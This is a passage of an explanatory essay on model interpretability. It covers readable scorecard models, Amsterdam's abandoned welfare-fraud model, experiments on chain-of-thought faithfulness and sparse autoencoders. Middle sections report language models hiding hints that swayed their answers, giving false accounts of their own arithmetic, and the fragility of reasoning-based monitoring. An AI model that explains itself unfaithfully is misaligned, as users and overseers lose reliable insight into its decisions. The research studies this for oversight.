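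Some later evidence supports her. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an EBM that screened people for heart disease scored 0.8430, against 0.8439 for CatBoost, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences below 0.005 as unimportant. The EBM screened 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while one neural network took about 19 minutes.

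Other comparisons show a larger gap between readable and opaque models. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven data sets. On one, logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, scored 0.701 and XGBoost, another opaque combination of trees, scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974. But a decision tree scored 0.932 on that second data set, so much of the gap came from choosing the wrong kind of readable model.

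*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) ranked 16 methods, including the EBM, on 51 data sets using Elo ratings, the system used in chess. It fixed a standard random forest, another opaque combination of trees, at 1,000 points. Pipelines that combined several kinds of model did best, and they are much harder to read than one set of curves. However, the ratings depend only on how often a method wins, so beating the EBM by 0.0009, as CatBoost did on the heart data, would count as a full win.

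Opaque models have improved since then. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network, pretrained on millions of artificial tables, that scored 1,676 on the same leaderboard but ranked only 11th out of 99.

There is also no single readable method that a bank can simply adopt. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were the best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes, as a lender does when separating likely defaulters from the rest. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features, but remain competitive on tabular data, especially small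 data sets.

A lender therefore can't know how much accuracy it would lose by using a readable model until it has built a good one and compared it with the black box. Rudin proposes two policies. The stronger would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same problem. The weaker policy fits the mixed evidence better because it would make organisations run the comparison.

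### Being able to read a model and using it well

People may still misunderstand a readable model, even though the model serves as its own accurate explanation. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work through supposedly readable models. The more arithmetic operations a model required, the less accurately people could follow it.

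In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether readable models lead to better decisions. They ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups of roughly equal size. Four groups had a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and either showed or hid its weights. The fifth group had no model.

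All four groups with a model saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation differed. After ten practice apartments, they went through three steps for each of twelve more:

1. Guess what the model would predict.
2. See the prediction and say how confident they were in it.
3. Estimate the price themselves.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, and in the first experiment they also said they were more confident in the model. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model did. Everyone would have done better, on average, by copying the model.

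The final two apartments were unusual. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups departed from the prediction by similar amounts.

Three further experiments tested whether this result would hold:

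| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Were people who saw the weights worse at correcting the large error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high, closer to the US average | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before they saw the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, but not significantly with it |

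Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. The fourth experiment supports this, since a plain warning largely removed the difference. In the first two experiments, people made the worst price estimates when they had the most to read, which was when they saw the eight-feature model with its weights.

The participants were laypeople using one linear model for one task, so a trained loan officer might do better. The readable model did help the researchers, who designed the unusual apartments after noticing its high weight on bathrooms. Readability may help someone who has time to study a model for weak points more than someone who has to judge one case after another. Asking users for their own estimate first and warning them about unusual cases may help them more than showing them the weights.

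### A test for readable models

Calling a model readable usually rests on intuition. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a criterion that a regulator could check:

1. Divide the model into parts.
2. For each part, state what it does in words that the intended audience understands, and support the statement with a proof or an experiment.
3. Do the same for every place where parts combine.
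4. Continue until the statements cover the whole route from inputs to output.

One part of a medical model might produce a U-shaped curve of risk by age, lowest at 50, which a mathematician can verify from the formula. Another part might calculate risk from blood pressure. An explanation of these parts is incomplete until someone says whether the model adds the two risks or multiplies them. Merry and colleagues apply the criterion to PREDICT, a model that New Zealand doctors use to estimate heart disease risk, and conclude that it passes.

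A large regression model might fail this criterion, while a small neural network might pass. Passing shows that a model is explainable, but a model that fails may still be explainable. The criterion concerns only whether the statements are true of the model, and Merry and colleagues accept that an explainable model can be wrong about the world.

The two-feature apartment model would pass easily, because "Each bathroom adds $350,000" is true, clear and easy to verify. Yet many participants who could read that weight on the screen still accepted a price that made no sense for a one-bedroom apartment. A regulator would therefore need to test how people use the model as well as the model itself.

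### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019 Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find more errors and avoid another scandal. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to profile them, and it resigned over the affair in 2021.

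Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. Their article, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), is available from the Pulitzer Center, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the analysis behind it.

The city chose an EBM because people can see how it reaches a score. The model used 15 features, such as assets, past benefits and the number of registered addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city promised that Smart Check would make "transparent and explainable" which data had led to a flag.

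The designers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and then ran it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, which was 17.7% for applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% for those with it. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Westerners to be wrongly flagged. By a different measure, Dutch applicants fared worse, since 40% of the flags on them were mistaken, compared with 33% of those on other applicants.

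The city responded by weighting past cases in training by the applicant's nationality. On the old applications, this removed most of the gap. In mid-2023 the city tried the corrected model on almost 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city stopped the project in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000, and went back to relying on caseworkers. Its own analysis had found that the caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

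Reading the model could not have revealed these biases, because nationality and gender were not among its features and so had no curves to inspect. The city found the bias by counting the mistaken flags in each group, and it could have done the same with a black box. The corrected model was fair to Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on the old applications but unfair on the new ones, so the change probably came from the applicants, the investigators' judgements or chance. Lighthouse Reports attributes part of the poor performance to the 0.56 cut-off. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants, so a cut-off that suited the training data was probably too low in practice.

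Readability did make the model easier to examine and debate. The reporters could construct an imaginary applicant and see how the model scored them. A council of welfare recipients and advocates could argue about named features, and persuaded the city to drop several, including age. But the council still opposed the project, for a reason that making the model readable could not address. It thought that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

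Outsiders could hold Amsterdam to account mainly because the city released the model and ran the reporters' tests on its confidential records. COMPAS may be just as simple, but outsiders can't check it the same way because it is secret. Even Amsterdam's official information is incomplete. Its Algorithm Register marks Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, doesn't report the pilot's results and still lists better judgement than staff among the model's advantages.

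### Models that nobody can make readable

Rudin extends her case from tables to images. She describes networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training pictures, such as a typical sparrow's head, and add up the similarities to choose a label. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on. The comparisons are part of the model's calculation, though a neural network still determines what counts as similar.

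Nobody knows how to build a large language model that a person can read like a scorecard. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) agree with Rudin that a completely faithful explanation would make a black box unnecessary. They count language models among the opaque systems for which no such explanation exists. Rudin's proposed ban would not affect language models, because it applies only where a readable model performs equally well. People who want to know how a language model reached an answer must rely on the reasoning it writes out or on studies of the network's internal activity.

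## Do language models report how they reached their answers?

A language model asked whether to approve a loan may write several paragraphs of reasoning before its recommendation. This reasoning, called a chain of thought, reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, and many researchers treat it as one. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

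### How the text affects the answer

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. For each one it runs a calculation on the question and on everything it has written so far, so the chain of thought becomes part of the input to the answer. It works like scratch paper, because the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. If x is the question, c the chain of thought and y the answer, then

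x → c, and (x, c) → y

The answer depends on the question directly as well as through the chain of thought, so a detail in the question can affect the answer without being mentioned in the chain of thought. It can also slant what the model writes there. For example, a model might write that a woman's income is low for the size of the loan she wants, and then recommend refusal. The sentence about income may well have contributed to the refusal, but the model might have described the same income more favourably if the applicant had been a man.

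Training does little to make language models report how they reached their answers. Developers often train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, by rewarding correct final answers. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, point out that these rewards don't encourage models to write correct intermediate steps or give a full account of their reasoning.

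Researchers can test whether a chain of thought contributed to an answer by altering its text. The experiments in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut the text short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after every change, the model probably didn't need the text. If the answer changes, the text mattered, but it may still omit whatever biased the reasoning.

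If someone asks a language model to justify an answer it has already given, the justification can't have helped produce that answer. It may still be accurate, but the model has to reconstruct the reasons, and it can imitate the many human explanations in its training data.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

A simple sum shows how such a reconstruction can go wrong. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers at the company, which develops the Claude models, identified patterns of activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found two paths working in parallel:

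- One path estimated the size of the answer. A number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives roughly 92.
- The other path worked out the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

Together these give 95, the number close to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers had found the model using a different one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding.

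The tracing method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, so the researchers could have missed other paths. The model in this example was also justifying an answer it had already given without any written reasoning. If it had first written out the carrying, those steps might have become part of the calculation.

The false explanation would easily pass a simulatability test, because anyone who believed that the model carried the 1 would correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right.

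The same research also examined chains of thought. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. In a harder problem, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. Claude worked backwards from the suggestion, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The true value is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians. A reader could not tell from the written solutions alone that only the first described a real calculation.

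### The hint test

Tracing a model's internal activity took a person a few hours even for prompts of a few dozen words, so most tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. In 2023 Turpin and co-authors biased multiple-choice questions by reordering the options so that the correct one was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options.

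Later versions usually plant an explicit hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the chain of thought mentions the hint as a reason.

In April 2025 Anthropic published results from tests that gave hints to its Claude 3.7 Sonnet and to R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some hints were neutral, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in data attached to the question. Others presented the answer as something the model had gained unauthorised access to.

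| How often the reasoning mentioned a hint that the model had used | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all types of hint | 25% | 39% |
| Hints of the "unauthorised access" kind | 41% | 19% |

The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Models also tended to mention the hint less often on harder questions.

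Anthropic then tested whether training would make Claude mention more of its reasons. The researchers suspected it would if the model relied more on its written reasoning, so they trained it on difficult mathematics and programming problems, rewarding correct answers. Claude mentioned the hint more often at first, with relative increases of 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. But the rates levelled off at 28% and 20%, despite much more training.

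In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose those answers in more than 99% of cases, but in most scenarios their reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. When asked what increases the risk of cancer, one model argued at length that fish does, after a hint pointed to that answer.

These percentages are less exact than they look. A model may change its answer because it reasons differently the second time, and if the hinted option is correct, it may have solved the problem without the hint. Researchers also usually have another language model decide whether a passing reference to the hint counts as giving it as a reason. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, argues that a figure such as R1's 39% is therefore not an objective property of the model. Comparisons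 within one study are more reliable. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, though that study used only hints in which someone expressed an opinion.

### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting answers in the prompts, since few people include hidden answers in their questions. They asked models whether one thing was larger, later or further south than another, then asked again with the two things swapped. If a model answers No both times, its answers contradict each other, and at least one of its two arguments must be wrong.

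Gemini 2.5 Flash gave contradictory answers about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and answered No. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents and also answered No. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered No to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63%.

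The researchers put 4,834 such pairs to 15 models, ten times per question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on its reverse.
- Across all questions of the same type, such as which of two books is longer, the model leaned towards Yes or towards No by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question that the model got wrong more often was one where this leaning pointed to the wrong answer.

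| Model | Share of pairs that met all three conditions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% (two pairs) |

In Anthropic's hint test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning left out the hint 75% of the time. This figure differs so much from Arcuschin and colleagues' mainly because the hint test counts only cases in which the hint changed the answer. If a hint changed 100 answers out of 1,000 and the reasoning omitted it in 75 of those, the test's omission rate would be 75%, but the omissions would affect 7.5% of all the questions. Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all their pairs, including the many that the model answers correctly both ways.

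The 0.04% result doesn't mean that 99.96% of the explanations from the extended-thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet were true. The researchers' conditions exclude weaker inconsistencies, such as a model answering Yes in 14 of the 20 attempts at a pair when it should do so in 10. The researchers also planted no cue, so for most pairs there may be no hidden influence for the reasoning to omit. The model avoided some contradictions by declining to answer. On 27% of the questions, at least one of its ten attempts reached no conclusion. When the researchers let it write much longer chains of thought, it declined less often and contradicted itself slightly more.

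Contradictory answers don't prove that a model leaned toward an answer first and then produced reasoning to justify it. Changing the order of a question might change which facts the model retrieves, and its stated reasoning from those facts might still be how it reached each answer. Arcuschin and colleagues found that among models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 52% of those pairs involved inconsistent facts without any change of argument. In another 18%, only the argument changed, which differences in recall can't explain. They also estimate that about 2% of all the question pairs are still ambiguous, so the lowest rates of unfaithfulness in particular may partly reflect flawed questions.

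Some evidence from inside the models suggests that the leaning comes first. Arcuschin and colleagues found that the models' internal activity already partly encoded it before the models wrote any reasoning. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a similar result by Mirtaheri and Belkin for planted hints. Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers. Before the chain of thought began, the probes predicted whether the model would use the hint. Their predictions were as good as those of another language model that had read the whole text.

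Reasoning can also be unfaithful when the answer is right. On one problem from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every whole number n for which an equation could be solved. It tried one example for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that after "careful examination" there were no solutions for n = 2 or above. The conclusion was correct, but the text contained no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model classified the step as invalid. Arcuschin and colleagues tested models from three developers, and each developer's reasoning model took such shortcuts less often than its ordinary one.

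### Naming the change that would alter the answer

A refused applicant might ask the model what would have changed its decision. The reply would be a counterfactual explanation, which anyone who can rerun the model can check. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked such explanations from seven language models in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*.

The models had to judge from a few facts whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million and whether a patient had heart disease. For the income task, the facts were age and level of education, with 1,920 possible combinations. The researchers ran each model on every combination, so they knew which changes would flip its answer. They then asked the model to name such a change and tested that change in a new conversation.

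When the researchers asked for any change that would alter the answer, the models usually succeeded, averaging 97% on the income task. But many of the changes were far larger than necessary. The changes proposed by OpenAI's o3 always worked, yet when it had to make a house expensive enough to alter the answer, it proposed the biggest house available 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Such a large change reveals almost nothing about where the model's answer switches.

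On the income task, the models usually changed too little when asked for the smallest change that would work, so their success rate fell to 36%. Across all three tasks, they named the smallest effective change 14.9% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Random variation in the models' answers doesn't explain these failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, and 91.4% of the changes that had originally failed still failed under every wording. They also found no clear advantage for more capable models or for those that reasoned at length.

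An applicant who relied on such advice might raise their income to the stated figure and be refused again, or give up because the figure was higher than necessary. A bank can avoid both mistakes by running the model with different incomes.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses similar checks and also measures how closely the changes match the evidence human annotators marked as important. This added measure assesses plausibility rather than faithfulness.

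### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts omissions as misdescriptions. Any short account of a vast calculation has to omit most of it, so a chain of thought that doesn't mention the professor might still correctly describe other factors that influenced the answer.

The researchers tested three small models, whose chains of thought failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then replaced the whole text of those same chains with three dots. One model's answer changed in roughly 20% to 40% of cases with the professor hint, but the other models' answers changed in fewer than 20% of cases on most tasks. In another test, the researchers trained the model to forget a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For some models, at least half of the chains they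 could examine contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. However, this test counts a chain as faithful if any one step matters, so a chain can pass while leaving out the main influence on the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. They reasoned that if a model leaves out the hint only for lack of space, more attempts should make it more likely that at least one chain of thought mentions it. With the professor hint, one model's chance of mentioning it at least once rose to almost 90% over 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in data or in visual marks.

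The 90% rate of at least one mention in 16 attempts could occur even if a single answer rarely mentioned the hint. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. Most users read only one answer, which in that case would not mention the hint 87% of the time. Repeated attempts do show that the model can mention it.

Their strongest evidence is that part of the hint's influence on the answer passed through the chain of thought, even when the text never mentioned the hint. The hint changed the reasoning, which helped to change the answer. This refutes the claim that such chains of thought play no part in the answer, but a reader still can't learn about the hint from them. The later version, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026), extends the tests to reasoning models and says explicitly that not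 all chains of thought are faithful.

Barez and colleagues are closer to this view than their title suggests. They require a chain of thought to disclose the causes that matter and to contain only claims that the answer depends on, but not to match the internal computation step by step. By that standard, failing to mention a planted hint that decided the answer is a serious omission. They recommend keeping chains of thought for communication but checking them by other means before relying on them as explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which changes ordinary prompts to see what affects a model's behaviour, found that some chains of thought gave a false reason, while others said nothing false but left out an important part of the decision.

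### When a task needs written reasoning

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked whether chains of thought contain enough information to reveal what a model is doing, even when they are incomplete. Its study, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), treats the chain of thought as scratch paper. A model can take in a clue like "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is no reason to expect the chain of thought to mention it. If a clue takes several steps to work out, the model needs to write them down, so they should appear in the chain of thought.

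METR replaced multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers, which are hard to guess, and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts. It then gave the model one of 131 clues, ranging from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles that the model had to solve first. A correct answer therefore almost certainly meant that the model had used the clue. METR had already measured how well each model could work out each clue without writing anything.

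Of the 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complicated to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the chain of thought plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. The three clues that METR had copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were all simple enough for the models to use without writing anything.

METR's main result uses a relaxed definition of faithfulness that only requires a model to show every major step. In an invented example, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This counts as faithful because the model shows the steps, even though the dream is false. Under a stricter definition that requires models to acknowledge the clue, they did not do so reliably, even when the clue was complicated. METR also used an unusual prompt to get the models to use the clues, which they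 otherwise tended to ignore.

A further test may matter more to someone supervising a model. METR gave another language model the problem and the chain of thought, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of those without. Even for clues that needed no written reasoning, it caught about 99%. A chain of thought can therefore reveal that a model used a clue without describing how, as when a long, failed attempt at a problem suddenly ends in the right number.

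The false alarms would be a problem if misuse were rare. If one run in 1,000 used a forbidden clue, a monitor with these error rates would wrongly flag about 38 runs for each case of misuse it caught.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, calls monitoring a model's written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises why. When models reason in ordinary language, people can look for signs of intended misbehaviour, and sufficiently hard tasks force models to write their reasoning down. But changes in training or design could remove this opportunity, for example if future models reasoned in internal numbers without producing text. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist, co-wrote both *Chain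 of Thought Monitorability* and the paper by Barez and colleagues. The two positions are compatible, because written reasoning can help people catch a model planning something complicated and still be poor evidence of why it gave a particular answer.

The defence based on necessity applies much better to long calculations and plans than to the refused loan. A language model can probably say yes or no to a short application without writing anything first. The deciding factor could then be as simple as Anthropic's hints, and we would have no reason to expect the text to mention it.

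### Measurements on newer models

The hint test has become harder to use. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report of the tests done on the model, that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". The company said this was because recent models rarely showed the behaviour its tests relied on. That claim was too strong, since newer Claude models still switch to hinted answers, although less often when the hint is wrong. They mention wrong hints more often than correct ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models follow wrong hints comparatively often and rarely mention them.

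Mayne and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on catching a model out. One language model answers a question and explains its answer. Five others then predict what it will say about a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of their errors that the explanation removes:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

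If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most came from real data on matters such as heart disease, income and staff leaving their jobs. Every model's explanations helped, removing between 11% and 37% of the errors. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks. The conclusions were the same when the researchers used chains of thought instead of explanations written for users.

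However, at least 63% of the errors remained, and in 5% to 15% of cases the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so the men died both times. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

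The wider results don't show a general pattern of models concealing bias, although a single example like this might suggest one. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common than usual when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts. Because the score measures simulatability, a false explanation would still score well if it happened to give the right predictions, as Claude's description of adding 36 and 59 does.

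The argument from necessity weakens as models improve, because they can do more without writing anything down. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that this already casts doubt on the future of monitoring. It also found that developers can train models to write chains of thought that make their behaviour easier to predict, which also improved faithfulness. How well these gains would survive further training is still unknown. Outsiders will find this hard to check because the developers of many of the newest commercial models show users only a summary of the chain of thought.

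## Do accounts of a network's internal mechanisms pass the tests?

Heat maps and SHAP scores describe how a model's output depends on its inputs, and a chain of thought is text that the model writes. Mechanistic interpretability tries to describe the computation between input and output by identifying what a network represents internally and how each layer uses it. A complete description would remove the need to trust the model's own account of a decision. Researchers produced a partial description when they traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. But an account of a mechanism can also be plausible and false, so it needs its own tests.

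### Finding the parts

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every word. Studying an activation one number, or neuron, at a time is difficult because many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An activation of (2, 0) then means the first concept is present at strength 2. If the first two concepts are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and measuring along each of their patterns gives 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition works well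 only when few concepts are present at once. Each concept's pattern is an internal feature, as opposed to an input feature such as income.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover these patterns. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z, which says how strongly each internal feature is present. Its decoder multiplies each feature's pattern by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application to language models. In the standard version, training minimises

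‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

- ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one.
- Σ |zᵢ| is the sparsity penalty, the total strength of all the internal features in use.
- λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

If λ is 0.1, using a feature at strength 2 adds a penalty of 0.2, so it is worth using only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.2. Another version has no penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies this version to a network trained on recordings of brain activity.

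Neither version rewards patterns that people can understand. Šekrst and Geld (2026) stress in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that someone has to supply the meaning afterwards. A person or a language model looks at the passages in which a feature is strongest and writes a label, such as "Texas". The label is then scored on how well it predicts where the feature will be active in other text. A label can score well but fail on different data if it names something that only tends to accompany what the feature responds to.

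### Good labels for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, put these scores through the kind of test that Adebayo and colleagues had used on heat maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion weights. Each model came in several versions:

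- the ordinary trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but keeping the trained numbers that represent each word at the input and output
- the model as it was before any training
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word

For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 internal features and had a language model label them. They then gave the language model passages with certain words marked, and it used the label to judge whether the marks were in the right places. In the largest model, the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained one, and only the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, and earlier researchers had found that the scores separated the two in a single-layer model.

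Random networks can score well because an internal feature that responds to a single word is easy to label. A random network has learned nothing about banks, but the word "bank" still produces a distinctive activation that an autoencoder can pick out. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random networks, it was usually lower and did not grow in this way.

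This difference suggests that many of the trained models' features reflect something learned. The average label score doesn't show which ones, and a researcher who reports only that score has not ruled out that the features amount to a list of single words. The autoencoder may be faithful to both the trained and the random networks, since a random network also performs a kind of computation when it passes on the structure of its input.

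*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the problem is wider. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. According to the paper, attributions, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can also produce convincing findings about random networks. It proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state how uncertain it is and test it against specific alternatives.

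### Simpler tools on the same job

Another possible test of an internal feature is whether it helps with a practical task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, particularly prompts unlike those used to train the detector. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are weighted sums of the numbers in an activation, with weights fitted to labelled examples. Linear probes also take very little compute to train. Because of this and similar results from others, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

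A probe uses the whole activation, while a detector that uses only the autoencoder's features loses whatever is in the reconstruction error. This advantage of the probe doesn't depend on how good the autoencoder's features are.

Unlike a probe, which can only find something that someone has already labelled, an autoencoder can be used without knowing in advance what to look for. Comparing the two on detecting harmful intent, a known category, doesn't test this advantage in discovering unexpected behaviour. It is still a reasonable test of the claim that autoencoders recover the concepts a model uses. If a model had a clear internal feature for harmful intent and the autoencoder had found it, detection should have been easy.

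Internal features are also used for steering, in which a researcher strengthens a feature while the model is writing and sees whether the text moves towards the labelled concept. On *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for this task, sparse autoencoders did worse than a set of simple alternatives. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that the benchmark had underrated autoencoders. When they selected and labelled the features using supervised examples, autoencoders came close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. The original result may therefore have reflected how features were chosen and labelled as much as the features themselves. However, using supervised examples gives up much of the autoencoder's advantage over a probe.

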